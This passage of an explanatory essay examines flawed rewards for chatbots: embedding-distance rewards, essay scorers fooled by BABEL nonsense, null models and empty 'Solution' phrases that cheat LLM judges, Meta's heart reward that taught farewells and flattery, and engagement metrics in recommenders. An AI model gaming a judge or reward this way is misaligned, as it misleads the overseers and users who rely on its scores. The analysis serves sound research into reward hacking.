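The dual-axis model's lead over GPT-4o is large on synthetic dialogues and much less certain on real ones. In conversations between people and AI, which matter most for training an assistant, it got 34 of 44 right and GPT-4o got 30. GPT-4o did better on conversations between people, probably because most of them went well and it tends to label flawed interactions as correct. On a measure that weights both verdicts equally, the dual-axis model was slightly ahead on these conversations too (0.69 to 0.65).

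The comparison with untrained models probably exaggerates the benefit. The original Qwen model got only 7.3% right on the first test set, even though there are just two possible scores. It presumably often failed to give a usable score, so part of what it learned was how to answer in the right format.

When Chen and colleagues left the real dialogues out of the last stage, accuracy on conversations between people and AI dropped to 56.8%, not far above guessing.

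The researchers did not run a timing-only metric on these test sets, so their results do not show how often one would be wrong. They also lacked the resources to train a voice model on their reward. That reward is wrong on almost one in four real conversations with AI, and a policy trained on it might learn to exploit those errors.

Judges that focus on content can make the opposite mistake and overlook bad timing. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an assistant cut the user off with a relevant reply, and GPT-4o called the exchange "smooth".

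### Opposite rewards with the same aim

Developers have rewarded embedding movement since at least 2016. Chatbots at that time easily fell into loops, and two of them might say "See you later" to each other indefinitely. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wanted each speaker to keep contributing something new. They therefore rewarded an agent for moving away from its own previous turn:

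information flow = −ln cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)

where hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁ are the embeddings of two consecutive turns by the same agent. Turns with a cosine similarity of 0.9 earn 0.11, those with 0.5 earn 0.69, and those with 0.1 earn 2.30. The reward has no upper limit and grows fastest as the last connection between the turns disappears.

On its own, this formula would favour complete non sequiturs, but Li and colleagues combined it with two terms that depend on the words. They gave the formula a weight of 0.25, and gave another 0.25 to a term that rewards turns unlikely to get a dull answer such as "I have no idea". The remaining 0.5 went to a coherence term, which they added to avoid high-reward replies that were ungrammatical or incoherent. This term measures how predictable a reply is from the preceding turns, and how predictable the preceding turn is from the reply.

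Li and colleagues trained the model by letting two virtual agents talk to each other, and compared it with a model trained for coherence alone. The new model's simulated dialogues lasted 4.48 turns on average before a dull reply or a near-repetition ended them, compared with 3.40 for the other model. Because the reward discouraged both of these endings, the longer dialogues show little more than successful training. The human judgements are more informative. Judges preferred the new model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the other model's 12% of the time. Their preferences for single replies were nearly even (40% to 36%), though they found the new model's easier to answer (52% to 23%).

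The conversations also had new faults. The reward compares a turn only with the same agent's previous one, so it does not penalise longer cycles. In one dialogue, the agents repeatedly asked each other's name and age. The model also sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic and tended to end its turns with a question.

Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuLπ*, has almost the same aim, which is for the agent to keep adding information and move the conversation forward. But the reward has the opposite sign. One of its three components, Consistent Flow, learns by minimising

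max(0, Δ − cos(previous turn, current turn) + cos(previous turn, random utterance))

The penalty disappears once the agent's current turn resembles its previous one more than a random utterance does, by a margin of Δ. The agent would normally avoid the penalty by repeating its previous turn word for word.

Judges also preferred these conversations to those of a GPT-2 baseline, by 76% to 13% on one dataset and 71% to 17% on another, close to Li and colleagues' 72% to 12%. Neither paper tests its movement term separately, and both combine it with terms for coherence, so we can't tell whether the movement term helped in either case.

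Li and colleagues penalise turns that are too similar, and Khandelwal penalises turns that are too different. The two rewards are compatible within those limits, so a good conversation might lie in between. TRACE's link between repetition and low ratings supports Li and colleagues' penalty on similar turns.

Staying on topic is not reliably good or bad either. Gooding and Grefenstette found that when replies were becoming less relevant, ratings were lowest in conversations where the user's messages stayed close to what had come before, an effect they call "coherently wrong".

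A reward can also measure distance from fixed examples of bad replies. *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (Cho, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a model for moving away from dull replies and for surprise, length and questions. With the paper's algorithm, GPT-2's average similarity to dull replies fell from 0.71 to 0.60, its replies grew from 10.4 to 14.5 tokens, and the share with a question rose from 31% to 56%. Ten people who chatted with the models rated GPT-2's engagingness at 1.6 out of 2 after this training, up from 1.1. The scoring guide for a related rating, empathy, gave partial credit for asking a question, so that rating partly measured something the model had been trained to do.

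### The replies that score best

According to the formulas, a policy that maximised only closeness to the user's message would copy the message exactly. One that maximised only closeness to the user's goal would restate the goal, and one that maximised only information flow would reply on an unrelated subject.

In the printer dialogue, the three numbers stand for printing, networking and shopping. The goal is at (5, 0, 0), the assistant's reply about the Wi-Fi is at (4, 3, 0), and the user's objection is at (3, 4, 0). The table compares four possible next replies.

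| Reply | Embedding | Distance from user's message | Distance from goal | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explains how to reinstall the driver | (12, 5, 0) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| repeats the user's message | (3, 4, 0) | **0** | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| restates the goal | (5, 0, 0) | 0.40 | **0** | 0.22 |
| asks about running shoes | (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 1 | **unlimited** |

The first reply's similarity to the user's message is (12×3 + 5×4) / (13 × 5) = 56/65, or 0.86, so its distance is 0.14. The first reply is the only one that could help, but it does not come first in any column. A reply that recommended the wrong driver could have the same embedding and earn the same rewards.

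Topic drift leads to the same result as distance from the goal. If the assistant restated the goal instead of suggesting a new printer, drift would fall from 0.12 to 0.08.

A KL penalty limits how far a policy shifts toward repeating the user's message. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's replies repeat the message, that all its other replies are at an embedding distance of 0.14 from it, and that the reward is minus the distance. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the share of replies that repeat the message rises from 1% to 14%. With β = 0.02, it rises to 92%.

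Combining features does not always help. For example, adding a reward for information flow would not stop a policy from echoing the user, because that reward compares the reply only with the assistant's own previous turn. The policy would still receive it whenever the user says something new.

The formulas imply these extreme policies, but experiments so far have shown only milder versions. Li and colleagues' model drifted off topic but did not become incoherent; its reward gave coherence twice the weight of information flow. Of the eight bots that Jaques and colleagues trained on separate rewards, the one rewarded for replies that resembled the user's message got the lowest total rating, though the margins of error overlapped.

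### Opposite meanings, similar embeddings

Embeddings can depend more on a text's topic and wording than on the position it takes. This problem is harder to spot in a transcript than echoes or non sequiturs.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares two rewrites of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. One reverses the opinion by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other keeps the opinion but expresses it in different words. A standard embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the paraphrase 0.82.

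Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 such pairs from opinions people had posted on public-consultation platforms, and counted how often the faithful version was closer to the original. For comparison, they used people's votes on ordinary statements to count how often someone's own text was closer to the statement that person preferred. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

| Embedding model | Ordinary statements | Reversed or faithful | Reversed or faithful, after retuning |
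|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

To explain the gap, they split the difference between two similarity scores into a part that comes from stance and values and a part that comes from style and wording:

difference in cosine similarity = stance part + wording part

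Cosine similarity adds similarity in stance and similarity in wording together. This does little harm in ordinary discussions, because people who agree often use similar words. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements most similar to a person's own than for the least similar fifth. When stance and wording conflict, wording usually affects the similarity score more.

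The test was designed to be hard and concerns opinions instead of facts, but similar cases arise in ordinary troubleshooting. "Reinstalling the driver will fix this" and "Reinstalling the driver won't fix this" share most of their words, as do a user's "that worked" and "that hasn't worked". A feature that measures how far the user's messages move in embedding space may therefore hardly depend on whether the advice helped.

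A reward based on embedding distance can therefore favour the wrong content as well as ignore the right content. Suppose a policy earns reward for staying close to the original statement in the political example. The reversed version scores 0.05 higher than the faithful one, so with β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of producing the reversed version rather than the faithful one by e^2.5, or about 12.

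Retuning reduces the problem. Blair and colleagues trained the embedding models on other synthetic examples in which wording and stance conflict. This produced the figures in the last column and raised accuracy on ordinary statements by 0.8 to 3.4 points. They also left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used people's votes on a topic to learn which directions in its embeddings matter, which scored 81.1% on the reversed statements. Both methods make distance depend more on what a text claims, so the reward becomes less purely structural, and someone has to decide which differences in content should count. Even the best of these versions ranks the reversed statement first in nearly one case in five.

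## How can style earn reward without substance?

A scorer that reads every word of a reply can, like embedding distance, respond more to wording than to meaning. Pairs of replies that differ in only one respect can reveal this fault.

### The matched-pair test

A policy can raise its score by style alone when the score responds to an answer's form but not to its content. Two comparisons can test for this, both starting from the same correct answer to the printer question. The first adds headings, a friendly opening and more words but keeps the advice, so any change in score comes from the form. The second changes only the advice, blaming the ink instead of the driver in the same layout and at the same length, so any change in score comes from the content.

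The sizes of the two changes matter too. Suppose a scorer gives these marks:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Polished | 0.80 | 0.78 |

This scorer gives the right advice a score only 0.02 higher than the wrong advice, but it gives a polished reply 0.30 more than a plain one. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right advice over the wrong advice by e^0.2, or about 1.2, when both replies are equally polished. It multiplies the odds of the wrong, polished reply over the right, plain one by e^2.8, or about 16.

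A scorer that receives only form always fails the second comparison if both replies have the same measurements. A scorer that reads the text has to be tested. Good pairs are hard to make because a longer version of an answer usually contains some extra information.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

Automated essay scoring is the clearest historical case. E-rater, a program from the US-based Educational Testing Service (ETS), measures features of an essay and combines them in a linear formula fitted to human graders' scores. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes how crude some of these features are. The program rates development and organisation by the number of sections and their average length, and lexical complexity by word length and rarity.

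In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that generates an essay of mostly well-formed nonsense from up to three keywords. One of these essays, which included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration," scored 6 out of 6.

Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate schools. All of them scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. BABEL wrote only about 500 words at a time, so Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two shorter ones. Education Week (2014) described a demonstration in which a nonsense essay scored 5.4 out of 6, placing it in the 90th percentile. The Gettysburg Address, at 271 words, got only 2s and 3s from several early scoring programs.

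ETS then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions for *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the five kinds of task, but changed no scores on a task that asks students to summarise and compare two sources.

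E-rater's own features were enough to identify these essays. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on them, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error. BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its values on one feature did not overlap with the students' values. A linear formula that gives credit for rare words keeps adding credit as the words get rarer, so it scored vocabulary outside the students' range as excellent.

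When Cahill and colleagues ran the classifier on 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged 90. Human graders had given 89 of these the lowest score or judged them unscorable. Perelman objects that the classifier solves a nonexistent problem, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. Students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, though, and he expects the classifier to miss that. Cahill and colleagues concede that a mixture of sense and nonsense would be harder to detect. Their classifier detects patterns in one generator's output, which is much easier than detecting that a text has no meaning.

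BABEL removes the content and keeps the form. An earlier ETS study, which Cahill and colleagues summarise, came closer to changing only the form. Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The two results are compatible, because a small change in style can have little effect while a large one earns top marks, and nothing in training limits a policy to 5%.

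Some students may already have earned higher essay scores through style without substance. E-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer, gave essays from mainland China higher scores than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that this might be partly because coaching schools have students memorise well-written passages that a human grader would recognise as off topic.

### Can a judge that reads the text do better?

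Developers now often use a language model as a judge to rank other models and supply rewards. The judge has access to a reply's meaning, so one might expect it to reject nonsense.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether replies without substance can score well. They used "null models", programs that give the same reply to every question. Their best one won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged all three benchmarks.

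However, style explains little of this success. Zheng and colleagues first tried constant replies that merely praised themselves as accurate and well organised, and these won less than 1% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. The successful replies imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so GPT-4 failed to identify which text it was supposed to assess.

AlpacaEval adjusts scores in favor of short replies to offset judges' bias toward long ones. The null model's reply was short, so this correction made its cheating more effective, raising its win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%. A policy can thus earn reward from a correction for one style feature without improving anything.

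Zheng and colleagues designed their replies, but a policy can also find empty replies by itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy collapsed into writing phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. These phrases look like the first line of a good answer, and they often fooled judges even when the judges had the correct answer for comparison. Training judges further on such examples made them harder to fool.

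Some judges still accept empty answers in late 2026, but a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) estimates the risk by multiplying how often the policy writes an empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. If 4% of the policy's replies are empty answers and the judge accepts 10% of those, the experiment's training produces about one undeserved reward per step, or 300 over a full run. That was enough for a policy to learn to exploit a deliberately flawed judge. The experimenters expected fewer than 0.17 undeserved rewards per step from another judge and did not train against it. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes, as with the film quote that Clay and colleagues rewarded.

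### Rankings that subtract style

People who compare chatbots are also swayed by form. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published a version of the ranking that tries to remove the effect of style. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The new version adds a term for style:

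probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z measures how their replies differ in style, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Other terms count headings, bold text and lists.

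Length mattered far more than the other features. With style removed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

This is a weaker, statistical substitute for the first half of the matched-pair test, because nobody rewrote the same answer in two styles. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that length may correlate with real quality. For example, explaining each step in a reasoning problem makes a reply both longer and better. The correction would then remove credit the model deserved.

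A year later, Arena's *sentiment control* extended the method to tone by adding the number of emoji and a rating of how positive a reply sounds. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. In such cases the tone is part of what the user wanted, so treating it as mere style would be a mistake.

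Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings under this correction. The Llama result is relevant because Meta had customised that version "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the site, reproduced in Willison (2025). The site added the publicly released version separately and tightened its rules.

Style control has since become fairly common, though not universal. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes it in a competing ranking. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped using it by default for search-based chatbots in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

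In 2026, Arena found another such bias. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. This may be because voters like a reply that matches the style of the conversation so far. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a correction in May.

Arena has also added rankings that do not depend only on votes. Since July 2026 it has ranked models by factual accuracy as well as preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. That month it also introduced a ranking by reward models trained on users' votes. These reward models could favor the same styles as the voters.

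Arena's ranking of AI agents, launched in June, uses signals from user behaviour and from how the work proceeds, and two of these were flawed. One rewarded a model for fixing a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The other measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit either. Arena changed both formulas in the autumn. For the second, it also replaced simple rules for spotting failures with a language model that examines each command's purpose and result.

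### A reward for hearts

Meta has tested a reward that predicts users' reactions in its chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. A heart is a deliberate rating, so it is not strictly a structural signal, but the design is otherwise the same as with a structural target.

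Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, each on at least a million user messages.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Strongest |
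|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions at the end | baseline | about half | about half |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The most strongly trained model got 28% more hearts, but it said "bye" four times as often. When a user opened with a greeting, a tuned model said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time.

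Users tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation that went well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. Both the farewell and the heart followed from the user being satisfied and about to leave, so the farewell did not earn the heart by itself. The reward model had learned which words appear at such moments, and the policy learned to use those words at other moments. The policy also asked fewer questions, because a question keeps the conversation open. Pang and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they selected replies that users would answer.

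But farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. Even if responses with an added "bye" had remained twice as likely to receive a heart, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would have increased total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users may well have liked that tone, so not all of the 28% gain should count as reward hacking.

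Han and colleagues report a 16% drop in helpfulness, but the percentage means little because the score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model gives the reply from the version without the heart reward about a 56% chance of being preferred.

Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. Its gain in hearts was barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can send many.

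Han and colleagues had guarded against length bias, the most familiar problem. The reward model's scores barely correlated with length (0.10), and the strongest version's replies were 2% shorter than the baseline's. The policy learned other features of style instead. Han and colleagues also observed that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. In terms of the matched-pair test, its score depended on a reply's form and very little on its truth.

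### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for entertainment and companionship. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. Other models predicted user behaviour, such as whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

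After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new version with the current one in a week-long randomised test. The team measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the product, and depth, which is how much they used it, counting only people who used it at all. Seven of the eight new versions improved engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model for user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet breadth rose only 0.05%, and depth fell 2.9%. Another reward model, for conversations with Meta's own testers, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy to produce replies that the first reward model could not score reliably.

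Emoji use also rose sharply around this time, and Nie and colleagues treat the excess as part of the problem. But the rise began with version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%, so emoji use alone cannot explain the failure.

Whether content improved depended on whether anyone scored it. Annotators marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and these violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Mathematics and programming had little to do with being engaging, and version 7 did worse at both than the standard Llama model of the same size. It scored 50.5% against 68.0% on a test of competition mathematics and 66.6% against 86.0% on a programming test, even though the team had mixed general training data back in. The comparison covers all of the training, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the reward.

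### Why not reward the users' reactions directly?

Predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues still decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
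- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others, so the predictor can score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

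The first two biases are more dangerous for training because they change which of several replies to the same message scores best. The second closely resembles what happened with hearts. The other two mostly add the same amount to every candidate reply, because the candidates share the same conversation. A bonus that every reply to a prompt receives cancels out under the KL-penalised objective. Such biases could still do harm if a reply can change the kind of conversation, for instance by turning a neutral chat romantic.

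The team therefore used these predictions only as an extra criterion when choosing good replies for the model to imitate. This limits how strongly the policy can optimize for them, but the chosen replies can still have the same biases.

### Emoji that the reward could not see

Hiding a stylistic feature from the reward model does not always remove a bias toward it. Nie and colleagues deleted all emoji from replies before scoring them, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 training steps.

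They attribute the rise in emoji to the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so a policy writes more emoji when earlier turns contain them. The team's training method makes this worse because its prompts are unfinished conversations from recent use of the product. If one version of the model uses many emoji, they end up in the prompts for the next version, regardless of what the reward model is shown.

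Correlated features could also have contributed. Deleting the emoji from an exuberant reply leaves the exclamation marks and excited wording, which the reward model may score highly. Suppose 20% of replies are exuberant and contain 0.8 emoji on average, while the rest contain 0.05, for an overall average of 0.2. If training raises the exuberant share to 57%, the overall average rises to 0.48, even though the reward never depended on emoji and neither type of reply changed. The experiment had no run with emoji removed from the prompts, so it cannot separate this explanation from copying.

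Removing a style feature from the reward does not remove it from the policy. For example, if a structural reward omits reply length, the policy may still write longer replies because the conversation already contains long ones, or because length is correlated with something the reward does measure.

### Meta's countermeasures

Nie and colleagues responded by controlling style at several points in training. Before fitting the reward model, they discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji. The remaining pairs are closer to those in the second half of the matched-pair test, so the reward model has to use other differences between the replies to predict which one annotators preferred.

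The team also compared how often each style feature appeared in preferred and rejected replies, and checked the policy for sudden changes after each training stage. A separate program removed overused phrases and repaired broken formatting in the training examples and prompts. Phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" had each appeared in 3% to 4% of replies, and repetitive phrases fell by 60% in real use. Some replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The team penalized long replies and changed how training treated the end-of-reply marker, and these repeating replies became 57.8% less common.

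After version 12, the team also began to treat it as a warning if a new version's win rate according to the reward models was too high. They wanted it below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit and improved engagement again. But the limit is based on one failure and a handful of successes, so the exact number deserves little confidence.

Emoji proved hard to suppress. The team changed its annotator instructions and training data after version 12, and emoji use fell from its peak. But in version 15, the share of replies with emoji was still more than three times its version 1 level. Most of these measures also depend on someone noticing a feature of style and adding it to the list, although newer methods can find and penalise such features automatically during training.

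## What does the record of recommender systems predict?

Meta faced similar problems before it built chatbots, because Facebook has long ranked posts by how people react to them. A *recommender system* chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, and most large platforms rank these mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Like a structural reward, an engagement metric records that someone opened a video but not whether the video was accurate or useful. Platforms have replaced their metrics several times, usually after seeing the effects of optimising the old one.

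### Clicks and clickbait

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to attract views. This favoured videos with enticing titles and preview images, even if people clicked and then left. In a post about why it changed this, YouTube gave the example of cleavage in preview images.

Bad recommendations can also raise the number of clicks. YouTube later described a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video of someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then on another like it, and so on until the footage appears. A good first recommendation would have led to one click, but four bad ones followed by a good one lead to five. Turn counts have the same fault, because they rise when a user has to ask about the printer again.

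YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. YouTube took this as a success, writing that more watching "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

### Watch time and long videos

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that picks candidate videos and then ranks them. The ranking model learns from past showings, where each watched showing is weighted by the number of seconds watched and each of the others has a weight of 1. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people watch it for an average of 300 seconds. The watched showings then have a total weight of 20 × 300 = 6,000, and the others have a total weight of 980. The model learns the ratio, 6,000/980, or about 6.1, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds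 per showing.

This method gives long videos more influence, because people spend more time on a long video even if they like it no better. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the link between video length and watch time in more than 20 billion records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Over 11 months, the app showed long videos more and more often. Zhan and colleagues blame the goal of maximising watch time, and warn of a feedback loop in which a model trained on these showings favours long videos even more. Some of the shift could have come from creators uploading longer videos.

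Their remedy is to compare watch times only among videos of similar length. For example, watching 12 seconds of a 15-second clip might beat 70% of views of similarly short clips, while watching 40 seconds of a five-minute video might beat only 30% in its group. The model is trained to predict these percentages, so video length is no longer counted as interest during training. But the last step converts each prediction back into seconds, so the 40-second view again scores higher than the 12-second one. Zhan and colleagues keep this effect on purpose because they want to predict watch time accurately. The correction therefore improves the prediction without changing the goal. Researchers were still proposing new corrections in 2026, as in *DADF*.

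Creators responded to the metric too, sometimes in unhelpful ways. In its post on watch time, YouTube warned them against padding their videos and against shortening them so that more viewers would reach the end. It explained that the system optimised each video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

### Facebook's reward for discussion

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions", and expected people to spend less time on the site at first, according to Fortune (2018). This goal sounds much better than watch time. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection between people and less media consumed alone.

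However, a ranking system needs something it can measure. In an announcement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed* (2018), Facebook promised to favour posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Pang and colleagues used a similar structural target for a chatbot, whether the user writes back. An argument produces as many comments as a friendly exchange, and often more.

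That autumn the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that one post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or each other. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, but Facebook's own staff similarly found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage (Political Wire, *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*, 2021). Facebook stood by the change and argued that the divisions had older causes (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

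Critics have also focused on Facebook's emoji reactions, each of which counted five times as much as a like from 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The Cato Institute replied that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so most of the extra weight went to posts people loved. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a ranking compares individual posts, and a post that made people angry still earned five points for each angry reaction. Facebook later cut the weight of "Angry" to zero.

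The new ranking did not make users noticeably less happy overall. In a 2018 test, it raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Both results come from internal documents cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The harm that Facebook's staff described was concentrated in news and politics, so it can easily be hidden in an average over all users.

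### How more use can mean less benefit

Advertising gives platforms a reason to keep people watching. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can serve them badly if it measures that happiness by how much they use it. They compare such a platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest was hoping to stop eating.

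In their model, a user goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the user stays interested with probability q and is otherwise done, which means that further items are worth nothing. But with probability p, an item also triggers an impulse to go on to the next one, whether or not the user is done. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. On average,

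session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that the user wanted. The second covers the items consumed on impulse afterwards, which have no value to the user and each lower the benefit by W. If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't visit, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.6.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
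|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| more moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| too moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from five items to eight. One raises the benefit to 4.8 and the other reduces it to zero, but a platform that sees only session lengths can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps increasing moreishness, its metric improves steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions are always those with zero benefit.

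Some moreishness can be good for users if it comes with better content. If v rises with p according to v = 1.6 + 0.8p, the benefit peaks at 4, when p is 0.5 and the session has six items. The longest session has about 11.5 items, at p = 0.87, and the benefit there is again zero.

A teaser at the end of a chatbot's reply would raise p, since it tempts people to continue when they already have what they need. In the model, users decide whether to come back by considered judgement, which is a reason to prefer return visits to session length as a metric. This assumes that users know roughly how much they gain from a visit. If they overestimate it, they may keep returning even if the visits leave them worse off.

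### A signal with a ceiling

Engagement can mislead even when users have no impulses to resist. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, with some random variation. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and −1 to everyone else, with an average of zero. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never recommending niche items.

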